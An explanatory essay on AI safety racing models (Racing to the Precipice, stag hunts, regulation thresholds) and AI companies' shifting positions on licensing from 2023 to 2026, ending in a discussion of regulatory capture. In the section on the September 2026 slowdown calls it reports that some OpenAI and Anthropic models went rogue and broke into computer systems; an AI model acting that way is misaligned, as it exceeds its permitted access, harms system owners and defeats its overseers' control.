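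Schelling adds that a rule can change how other people interpret a choice. A hockey player who chose to wear a helmet might look like a coward, but nobody thinks a baseball player is timid for wearing the batting helmet his league requires. Similarly, investors might take an AI company's voluntary delay as a sign that its model has problems, but they would have no reason to conclude that from a delay the law imposed on every company.

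Schelling also asks how many people must hold back before they are better off for it, even though others take advantage of them. In the worked example, both labs must hold back. For whaling ships, the number depends on how many stay outside the agreement. If enough ships hunt without limit, the whales disappear anyway and no group of ships gains by holding back. The temptation to stay outside also grows as more ships join, because there are more whales left to catch. By contrast, ships that haven't paid for a lighthouse can use its light without making it dimmer for those that have.

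To the extent that customers go to whichever company releases first, a company that tests before release loses business to its rivals, much as a fisher who limits their catch alone leaves more fish for others. Shared safety research is more like a lighthouse, which also helps ships whose owners didn't pay for it. A few companies might reasonably fund such research even if nobody else does. Requiring hockey players to wear helmets was easier than either, because a league can bind every player.

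### Racing to the precipice

Real companies can choose how much to test, and there are more than two of them. The best-known model with both features is *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), which Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published. It works as follows:

- There are n teams. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
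- A team's score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds powerful AI first.
- The winner's AI is a success with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
- Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e. Here e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

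Cutting corners can decide the race when μ is small, but a team gains little from it when μ is large, because skill then matters a lot.

The paper then finds the Nash equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing its own safety level alone. In the simplest case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. All teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/μ. But the cut also raises the risk of disaster by ε if that team wins, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the loss, which happens at s = μ/(en). If this is more than 1, they choose complete safety. The chance of disaster is 1 − s.

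With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, each team chooses s = 1/2. Because both cut safety equally, neither gains an advantage in the race, and the cuts only add danger. Each team has a half chance of winning and, if it wins, a half chance of success, so its expected payoff is 1/4. If a rule made both teams choose s = 1, each would still win half the time, but the winner would always succeed, so each team's expected payoff would be 1/2.

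If each team knows its own capability but not the others', weaker teams take more risks. If everyone knows everything, the winner's safety depends on its lead over the second team: it chooses s = Δ/e, where Δ is the difference in capability between the two, or complete safety if Δ is larger than e. With μ = 1, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
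| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Adding teams usually makes a disaster more likely. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, this is because each team is less likely to win and so less likely to face the consequences of cutting safety, while cutting safety improves its chances as much as before. The exception is when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many others. For example, with μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk of disaster from 3% to 1.3%.

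Lower enmity between teams always reduces the risk, so Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology and merging projects. They were surprised to find that teams are safest when no team knows its own capability or any other's. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut corners that it would otherwise lack.

This need not count against disclosure laws for AI companies, because the information in the model is about capability, not about how careful each team is being. Telling rivals that a company is two months from a breakthrough could make them rush, whereas showing them that it has completed its safety tests could reassure them. An authority could also collect information on capabilities without passing it on. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can hinder trust and make agreements harder to reach.

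### What makes cooperation likelier

Askell and colleagues start from a two-company game like the one above and ask what would make it rational to cooperate. They identify five factors, each of which corresponds to a number in the worked example:

- **High trust:** each lab thinks it more likely that the other will test.
- **Shared upside:** both labs get more than 6 when both test.
- **Low exposure:** a lab that tests alone gets more than 1.
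- **Low advantage:** a lab that rushes alone gets less than 8.
- **Shared downside:** both labs get less than 3 when both rush.

A licence with penalties affects the last two, because it reduces both the 8 and the 3. The paper proposes four other strategies: correcting false beliefs about how far companies' interests conflict, joint research on safety, more openness to outside oversight, and rewards or penalties for meeting high standards.

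Trust and incentives affect each other. If a penalty makes rushing less attractive to company B, company A has more reason to expect B to test. In a stag hunt, where each company prefers to test if the other does, that may be enough to make A test too. Distrust can also build, with one company's suspicion making the other more suspicious. Close competition strengthens the incentive to rush, because a company that is only just behind can take the lead by cutting corners.

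Askell and colleagues also ask why companies in other industries where speed is valuable, such as pharmaceuticals, don't race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers already make unsafe products expensive for those companies. If that is right, a race between AI companies is dangerous mainly because these pressures are weaker for them, and licensing would be one way to strengthen them. The comparison supports some form of regulation more than it supports licensing in particular, since liability and customers also discourage unsafe products in those industries.

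### When regulating a race helps

A rule against skipping precautions can also do harm if the precautions were not worth much. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) tries to work out when this happens. In its model, two teams race over many rounds. Playing safe costs money and advances a team at speed 1, while playing unsafe is free and advances it at a higher speed, s (not the safety level from the previous model). The teams share a small benefit in each round, and there is a large prize at the end. A team that always plays unsafe loses everything with probability p, and one that plays unsafe half the time does so with probability p/2. Teams tend to copy whichever strategies have earned the most.

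In a short race, the final prize matters far more than the benefits along the way. Two unsafe teams finish s times as fast as two safe ones, but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − p. Both would do better playing safe if s(1 − p) is less than 1, or equivalently if p is above 1 − 1/s. But safe play spreads without help only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s), because an unsafe team that meets a safe one takes the whole prize.

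If skipping safety makes a team 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, the danger is great enough that teams learn to play safe without regulation. Below 33%, every team gains from speed, and making them play safe lowers their average payoff. Regulation helps between the two, where the teams would be better off if all played safe but end up playing unsafe. With more than two teams, the upper threshold rises, so regulation helps in more cases. A larger group is more likely to include a reckless team, and one is enough to take the prize from all the careful ones.

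In a long race, where teams earn most of their money along the way, the advice reverses. Safe play spreads by itself, sometimes even when taking more risk would raise the average payoff. In those cases, the regulator should encourage speed.

The lower threshold reflects only the racers' interests, because Han and colleagues measure welfare by the racers' average payoff. Their conclusions for short races stayed the same when racers shared the harm from a setback, but this still leaves out people outside the race. If an accident can hurt the public, a 20% risk may be well worth preventing even if every company in the race would accept it. It is also unclear whether AI is a short race or a long one. Companies already earn billions from each generation of models, as in the long race, but some of their leaders believe that a decisive prize is close.

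A regulator would often not know which side of a threshold it was on. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, therefore propose a binding agreement that companies can choose to join. Before the race, each team decides whether to commit to safety. The commitment holds only if both agree, and a team that then breaks it is slowed down as a penalty. A team that refuses can take risks without a penalty, but it cannot count on a careful rival, because committed teams in the model play safe only with each other. The agreement does better than punishing everyone who takes risks where safety is in the teams' common interest, and it does not interfere where speed is in their common interest.

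This is a good design if a company that refuses mostly hurts its competitors, who can respond. If a company that refuses can cause a disaster for everyone, the design is much less attractive, and a licence that covers all companies has an obvious advantage.

### An experiment with people

Experiments can test whether people behave as these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online to race in pairs, each acting as a company, and analysed the choices of 338 of them. In every round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them 1 step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

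The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. In each round, players also earned 1 unit each if both played safe and 2 each if both played unsafe. If only one played unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the safe one earned 0.6. The winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk was proportional to how often the winner had played unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

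The table compares what players did from the second round on with what two players who always made the same choice could expect to earn in a race of average length (nine rounds).

| Maximum risk | Expected earnings if both always play safe | Expected earnings if both always play unsafe | Unsafe choices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56.4% |

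At the two higher levels of risk, the players had a lot to gain if both played safe, but they still chose unsafe development more than half the time. The 2019 model predicts that players will learn to play safe at 90% risk, but these players played only one race, so they had little chance to learn.

Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would affect how often they played unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10% group later. Its higher rate of unsafe choices is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in regressions that control for factors such as nationality.

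In unplanned analyses, the best predictor of an unsafe choice was what the other player had just done. In one regression, the odds of playing unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had played unsafe. This is consistent with players being willing to be careful as long as their rival is, which is how people behave in a stag hunt.

The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to unsafe, but this effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just played unsafe against a safe rival, those who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to play unsafe again.

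The experiment can't show whether competition itself made players less careful, because all of them had a rival. The setbacks also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, and the stakes were a few pounds. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that policy should reduce the pressure to match a rival's unsafe behaviour, for example through monitoring or credible commitments. That seems reasonable, but they did not test any such policy.

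### Where the models fit badly

Real labs, unlike those in the worked example, are not identical. Suppose the paperwork and tests for a licence cost a large lab 1 and a small lab 4. The large lab gets 5 and supports the licence, while the small lab gets 2 and opposes it. A lab with a long lead may not need a rule. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a leader that knows it is far enough ahead chooses complete safety, because the second team could overtake it only by taking risks too large to make winning worthwhile. The same company may therefore test carefully one year and rush the next, after a rival has closed the gap.

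Companies also face the same rivals repeatedly. Suppose the two labs play the original game with every new model, and each tests until the other rushes, then rushes in every later round. A lab that rushes first gets 8 instead of 6 once, then 3 instead of 6 in every later round. Rushing first brings no gain on average if the chance of another round is always at least 40%. The labs could then keep each other careful without a licence. However, each must be able to see what the other does, and Askell and colleagues point out that it may be unclear whether a company is keeping to an agreement. They also note that very rapid progress would make the race more like a game played once. A company that believes the next model will decide the race has little reason to worry about how its rivals will respond afterwards.

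Liability can work like the penalty in the example. If rushing leads to an accident 10% of the time and the lab then has to pay 30, the expected cost is 3, which is enough to make it test. Liability is much weaker against rare disasters. A 1% chance of causing 1,000 in damage has an expected cost of 10, but a lab worth only 100 can't pay more than that, so its own expected cost is 1 and it would still rush. Courts may also struggle to hold any one company responsible for harms spread across society, such as people losing trust in what they read online.

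Finally, customers may pay more for a model that works reliably. If testing earned a lab an extra 3 from its customers, the lab would get 9 by testing and 8 by rushing when the other lab tests, and 4 by testing and 3 by rushing when the other lab rushes. Both labs would test, and no licence would be needed. Customers could plausibly pay more to avoid failures they notice, such as a coding tool deleting files. But Askell and colleagues argue that customers often can't judge how safe a complex AI system is, and that many of the people it could harm are not customers. A bank, for example, has much more reason to pay extra for a model that handles its accounts correctly than for one that refuses to help a stranger make a biological weapon.

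## What AI companies have said about mandatory rules since 2023

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the US Senate to create an agency to license AI developers. Two years later he told senators that a system of prior approval would be "disastrous". In June 2026 OpenAI proposed mandatory government tests of new models, and in November Altman called for limits on how capable AI may become.

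Changes like these are not necessarily dishonest, since a company can want a rule for everyone and still oppose one that does not cover a dangerous rival. But a company that only wanted to look responsible would also praise rules in general and fight each bill that might become law. It therefore matters whether a company supported regulation in principle or a specific bill.

### From a licensing agency to "disastrous"

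OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on May 16, 2023 that he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke those licences. He also called for safety standards and independent audits, with lighter treatment for small companies and open-source developers. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, endorsed licences for the most capable models the same month. Google, which was trying to catch up with ChatGPT, told the Commerce Department in June that existing regulators should handle AI in their own industries.

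OpenAI was less enthusiastic about the EU's AI Act, the one major law then under negotiation. Time reported in June 2023 that the company had lobbied EU officials to keep general-purpose models like its own from automatically counting as "high-risk" under the act.

In 2024, California considered SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire outside auditors, and hold back a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but not to get a licence. OpenAI opposed the bill in August, arguing that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state, and that the federal government should write such rules. Google and Meta also opposed it. Meta, which released its models' weights, objected that the bill would hold developers responsible for what other people did with an open model.

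Anthropic asked for amendments, including removing the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. After legislators made many of the changes, Amodei wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was a year old, said California should probably pass the bill.

OpenAI could oppose a state law and support a federal one without contradicting itself. But its objection that SB 1047 would slow innovation also applies to a federal law, and the bill would have required less than the licence Altman had proposed.

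In May 2025, two months after OpenAI's submission to the White House about the narrowing lead over China, Senator Ted Cruz asked Altman how harmful European-style prior approval would be to winning the AI race. Altman answered that it would be "disastrous". He was rejecting more or less the agency he had asked for in 2023. DeepSeek had since shown how close China was, but the chairman had also changed. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the 2023 hearing, wanted a licensing regime, while Cruz, who chaired the 2025 one, wanted to avoid one, and each time Altman's answer was close to what the chairman hoped to hear.

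Anthropic did not ask for licences in this period either. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law might have imposed pointless work and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore backed disclosure laws, which were fairly mild. It endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, before the governor signed it, and later supported the New York and Illinois laws. Amodei also publicly fought the 2025 attempt to block state AI laws without a federal law to replace them.

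### Money for elections

AI companies and their investors have funded political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections. The largest, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments and had raised $125 million by the end of that year. Its main backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. The committee wants one national framework in place of state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act.

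Meta put $20 million into a committee for California elections in 2025, and The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta's total for state races had reached $65 million. The same month, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

By early 2026 Leading the Future and Meta had $190 million between them. Anthropic had given $20 million to Public First Action, which was also seeking other donors. The difference is some evidence of which rules legislators could expect to be punished for supporting. It is weaker evidence about licensing, because no state was close to passing a licensing law. Much of the money went to fighting laws that only required disclosure and incident reports.

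### The plans of June and July 2026

Amodei changed his position after Anthropic built Claude Mythos Preview. He wrote that the model had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape" and concluded that the risks were now definite enough to regulate. Within six weeks, OpenAI, Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all published plans.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the most capable models be required to undergo an evaluation before public release by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. The requirement would take effect once CAISI had enough expertise and staff. CAISI would recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer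 could release the model without penalty.

Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, points out that the requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up. A government could weaken the rule without repealing it by underfunding the agency. Khan also worries about the order of events, because OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws on the same risks, which Congress can do in a day, while methods for measuring some of those risks do not exist yet.

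In an essay eight days later, Amodei proposed rules modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified outsiders would test each AI model above a compute threshold for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Anthropic (2026) published a more detailed framework alongside the essay. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A company that built a frontier model cheaply could fall outside these limits, and Anthropic suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later.

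In July, Hassabis proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under federal supervision. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he wrote that developers would at first share models for testing voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. Models below the frontier would be exempt. The industry would probably pay most of the cost, and the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs if the danger warranted it. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that he wanted the body running before the end of the year.

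Altman also proposed an international forum in the Financial Times on July 1. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), the forum would set AI standards and give access to the technology to countries and companies that follow them. He wrote that it could "guard against the commercial pressures that can lead to unsafe racing". He modeled it partly on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which he, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever had suggested copying in May 2023.

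### Who could stop a release

Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) presents the plans as remarkably similar, which is true of outside testing, but they differ on blocking releases. According to Axios, Amodei's plan is at the strict end, with a federal agency that could stop a model from the first day, while Hassabis's body would start with voluntary reviews.

The documents support a somewhat different order. In its framework, Anthropic lists several options for the power to block and says policymakers could begin with a lighter approach. Under one option, the agency would have to persuade a court. Under another, it could act only on a listed violation, such as an outside evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, and not on its own view of the danger. A developer could release a model without permission unless the agency intervened. The final stage of Hassabis's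 plan would require a pass for every release, which amounts to compulsory certification and makes his plan the closest of the three to a licence.

OpenAI's plan is the weakest on this point. Its compulsory tests would show each lab how careful the others had been, which helps in a stag hunt but not in a prisoner's dilemma. Companies would face penalties for breaking their reporting and safety duties and would remain liable for severe harm, but they could still lawfully release a model after a bad test result.

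All three leaders also proposed ways to deal with competitors outside the rule's reach. Hassabis would apply the test to any frontier model in the American market, whether Chinese or American, open or closed. Altman would offer access to American models as a reward for joining. Anthropic and OpenAI both want stricter controls on chip exports, which would slow Chinese developers. These measures would reduce what a careful American company stands to lose, but they would not fully solve the problem because a Chinese company could still sell its models elsewhere.

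### September 12 and the White House accord

The case for slowing down became more urgent in the summer of 2026. By early August, both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that some of their models had gone rogue and broken into computer systems, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Anthropic then paused some of its training, Nolan reported on September 2 in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026).

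On September 12 Amodei published an essay arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Altman, Musk and Hassabis agreed on social media the same day, Isaac (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, the four biggest labs set aside years of feuds in nine hours. *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Altman told Fortune the industry had to put egos and competition aside, and suggested that a joint plan might come soon.

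Calls on social media for a slowdown are not binding, and "slower" can mean many things. In *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown*, Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press that Amodei's detailed proposal included giving outside evaluators employee-like access, and that OpenAI also committed to that step. Three days later, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. The Straits Times (2026) describes the body as self-regulatory and modelled on FINRA in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. On September 21, OpenAI called for shared global standards in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. The same post says the company is building an automated AI researcher, which it aims to use for alignment work.

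The White House accord of September 29 was also voluntary. The labs promised to "self-police", a phrase that *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) repeats from press coverage. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

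The accord includes Meta and Nvidia, which were not among the four companies on September 12. But companies have only promised to hire an auditor and would not break the law by failing to do so, and a bad audit report would not stop them from releasing anything.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating confidentially in Congress. It shows how much can change between a principle and a legal text. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes its main terms:

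- The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.
- The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
- The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.
- Evaluators would register with the department but would not need a licence. The lab could pay them, provided the payment did not depend on the result.
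- The bill would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

Critics found Anthropic's draft weaker than Representative Jay Obernolte's FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI warned that without licensing, evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry".

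The draft's use of court enforcement was not a retreat, since Anthropic had listed it as an option in June and had a serious reason for it, to prevent arbitrary or political use of the power. The draft's treatment of evaluators is harder to defend. In the June framework, Anthropic had warned about companies shopping for lenient evaluators and suggested ratings, random assignment and perhaps licences as remedies. It had also said that Congress should override state law only with a federal regime at least as strong as the strongest measures in the framework. Anthropic told lawmakers that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite that part.

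The draft may have been an attempt to find something that could pass. Even so, a company worried about competitors still cares which parts it gives up first, and the first parts given up here would have made it hardest for a lab to release a risky model.

### The statements of November 30

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) went further and outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a way to pace the frontier as a whole. VandeHei and Allen report that the speed limit would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and that Amodei suggested giving the government authority to block training as well as release. He wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

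A company would face this wait with every model, but it could keep doing research with its older models, so it would lose less than the full 60 to 90 days each time.

Amodei still opposes a full stop, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He now takes a firmer line on state laws than the leaked draft did. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that a federal law should mainly set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and that complying with it should not shield a company from liability. Mowshowitz, who often criticises Anthropic for being too optimistic, strongly agrees with both points.

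Altman and Brockman published a statement the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and said that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. This would be a voluntary standard if the labs judged the demonstration themselves, and a licence if a public authority did. Such a licence would be much stricter than the CAISI evaluation OpenAI had proposed in June. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes the proposal as something for AI labs to agree on. The education technologist Stephen Downes called it a fancy way of saying there are no limits (*People must remain in control of the future*, Downes, 2026).

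Brockman signed, though he has also donated to Leading the Future. His signature and donations are compatible if he wants one strong national rule and no state rules, but they are harder to reconcile when state laws are the only ones in force, as they were when he signed. VandeHei and Allen count no new laws in the eleven weeks after September 12.

### Companies and investors that resist

Meta has given legal and practical reasons for opposing particular rules. It objected to SB 1047, and in July 2025 it refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Not all of its staff share its caution about regulation. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Meta among the companies whose employees signed the July letter on pacing AI.

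Open-weight developers generally have more to fear from a test before release than companies that sell access to a model. If a regulator finds a problem after release, a company like OpenAI can add a safeguard or withdraw the model. Nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, so a careful regulator would have to be stricter before release. This gives open-weight developers a good reason to oppose a licence and a regulator a good reason to want one.

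Nvidia sells chips to nearly all the developers, so slower AI development could reduce its sales, and it would lose customers in China under the export controls that Anthropic supports. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI. He argued that safe development has to happen in the open, where others can check it.

Andreessen Horowitz and other investors, who own shares in many start-ups, say that heavy rules protect large companies from start-ups. David Sacks agrees, and called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture. Amodei had answered Sacks in August, according to Fortune (2026), saying that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller ones, for example by exempting companies below a certain revenue. Huamani found other executives who objected for a different reason, bristling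 at the idea that their companies could not ensure safety on their own.

### The record in one table

| Company | Date | Position | Place in the market at the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | May 2023 | For a licensing agency | Clear leader |
| Google | June 2023 | For existing regulators, not a new agency | Catching up |
| OpenAI | August 2024 | Against SB 1047 | Leader, with closer rivals |
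| Anthropic | August 2024 | Cautiously in favour of the amended SB 1047 | Smaller challenger |
| Meta | Summer 2024 | Against SB 1047 | Leading American open-weight developer |
| xAI (Musk) | August 2024 | For SB 1047 | New entrant |
| OpenAI | May 2025 | Against prior approval | Leader, soon after DeepSeek's R1 |
| Anthropic | September 2025 | For SB 53 | Among the leaders |
| OpenAI | June 2026 | For compulsory tests without power to block | Among the leaders |
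| Anthropic | June 2026 | For compulsory tests with some power to block | Among the leaders |
| Google DeepMind | July 2026 | For voluntary tests that later become compulsory | Among the leaders |
| SpaceX (Musk) | September 2026 | For a slower pace | Behind the leaders |
| Anthropic | October 2026 | Draft bill with a narrow power to block, through the courts | Among the leaders |
| OpenAI | November 2026 | For proof of safeguards before each threshold | Among the leaders |
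| Anthropic | November 2026 | For power to block training and release | Among the leaders |
| Meta, Nvidia | December 2026 | Agreed to hire outside auditors | A developer behind the leaders; the main chip supplier |

AI companies have supported mandatory rules in principle much more often than they have supported specific bills. OpenAI is the clearest example. It asked for licensing when no licensing bill existed, and later opposed a milder bill. Anthropic has endorsed several bills that became law, but none of them lets a government stop the release of an AI model.

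### Three explanations

If companies mainly fear competitors that a rule would not bind, they should oppose rules with narrow coverage and become more hostile to regulation as competitors outside the rules catch up. OpenAI's turn against prior approval a few months after DeepSeek's R1 fits this prediction well, as does the effort in the 2026 plans to reach foreign developers. The opposition to SB 1047 fits less well, because that bill would also have covered OpenAI's main American rivals. Nor does the prediction match the American labs' response in July 2026, when Kimi K3 showed that China was close behind again and they asked for more regulation.

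If AI companies mainly wanted an advantage over smaller companies, the leaders would support costly rules, the companies behind them would resist, and a company would change sides only when its place in the market changed. This explanation doesn't fit the timing well. OpenAI was the leader from 2023 to 2025, but it supported licensing in 2023 and opposed it in 2025. Musk has supported rules while behind the leaders, and Meta has resisted them even though it could easily afford the paperwork. The explanation better fits companies' positions on the details of bills, since a company can favour regulation for good reasons and still prefer a version that suits it.

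If new evidence of danger drove companies' positions, they would shift at about the same time, whatever their place in the market, and those that saw the evidence first-hand would shift most. This roughly fits 2026, when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all proposed compulsory tests within a few months of Mythos Preview, and the calls to slow down followed the break-ins. But new evidence cannot explain why Altman wanted licences in 2023, when models were far weaker, or why he had changed his mind by 2025, when they were more capable. Even before the 2026 calls to slow down, the heads of leading labs had said at Davos that January that a slower pace would probably be better for everyone, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*.

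Politics probably explains some of the rest. In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models for a few weeks, and OpenAI then agreed to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. After that, the alternative to a formal test was improvised orders that nobody could plan around, rather than no rules at all. This may have helped Hassabis's proposal win praise so quickly, but it cannot explain the OpenAI and Anthropic plans, which came out just before the Commerce Department's order.

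A lab's support for licensing depends on both how dangerous it thinks rushing is and how much it fears outside competitors. In the example of the two labs, each gets 6 − L under a licence and 3 without one, so they support it only if L, their loss to an outside competitor, is below 3. If they then learn that rushing is more dangerous than they thought, and each now gets only 1 without a licence, they support it as long as L is below 5. A lab that put L at 4 would switch from opposing the licence to supporting it, even though its foreign rival was as close as ever. This seems to me the best single explanation of what happened in 2026, though it doesn't explain Altman's 2023 testimony.

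## Whether leading companies seek rules to keep out competitors

When Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, OpenAI was well ahead of every other AI company. Critics soon suggested that he wanted licences because smaller companies would struggle to get them. Since 2025, others have said much the same about Anthropic. If these critics are right, competition gives leading companies a selfish reason to support licensing, and legislators should be wary of any rule those companies help to write.

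### What economists would expect

Regulatory capture is the shaping of regulation to serve the regulated companies instead of the public. In the classic account, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and run it for their own benefit, because a few companies with a lot at stake can organise more easily than millions of customers who each lose a little. One thing these industries want from government is control over who may enter the market. Stigler pointed to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new major airlines since its creation in 1938. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* uses the analogy of drug companies designing an approval process for generic drugs that is too expensive for any of them to pass.

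Companies can also capture a regulator by keeping its rules too weak to constrain them. Critics accuse AI companies of this as well as of seeking rules that keep newcomers out. If the rules are too weak, they should be stricter for the leading companies, whereas rules that keep newcomers out should be loosened for newcomers.

Salop and Scheffman describe a narrower strategy in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). A company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its rivals' costs more. Suppose a rule adds 10 cents to a leader's cost per unit and a dollar to its rivals', and the market price rises by 50 cents as a result. The leader gains 40 cents on every unit it still sells. The strategy can work without driving any rival out of business, and the leader doesn't have to lose money first, as it would in a price war.

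Hayne Leland made the case for minimum standards in *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979). Sellers often know how good their products are when buyers do not. Suppose products are spread evenly in quality from 0 to 100, and a product of quality q costs q dollars to supply and is worth 1.5q dollars to a buyer. Buyers can't tell the products apart, so they pay what the average one is worth.

When products of every quality are on sale, the average quality is 50 and buyers pay $75. Sellers whose products have a quality above 75 would lose money, so they leave. The average falls to 37.5, buyers pay only $56, more sellers leave, and eventually nobody sells anything. If a law bans products with a quality below 33⅓, the average quality of the rest is 66⅔. Buyers then pay $100, which is enough to keep even the best seller in the market.

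But a seller of quality 90, who earns $10 under this law, would earn $52.50 if the law banned everything below 90. That stricter law would remove many products worth more than they cost. Leland likewise found that an industry that sets its own standard will often set it too high, though sometimes too low.

Askell and colleagues point out that AI customers often can't judge safety. Harm to people other than customers, which Leland's model leaves out, is a further reason for a standard.

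These theories, and the collective action problem, suggest different things about what a leading AI company would want from a law:

| If the company wants to | It would ask for | It would resist |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control entry (Stigler) | Broad power to refuse newcomers; limits on open-weight models | Approval for anyone who passes a published test |
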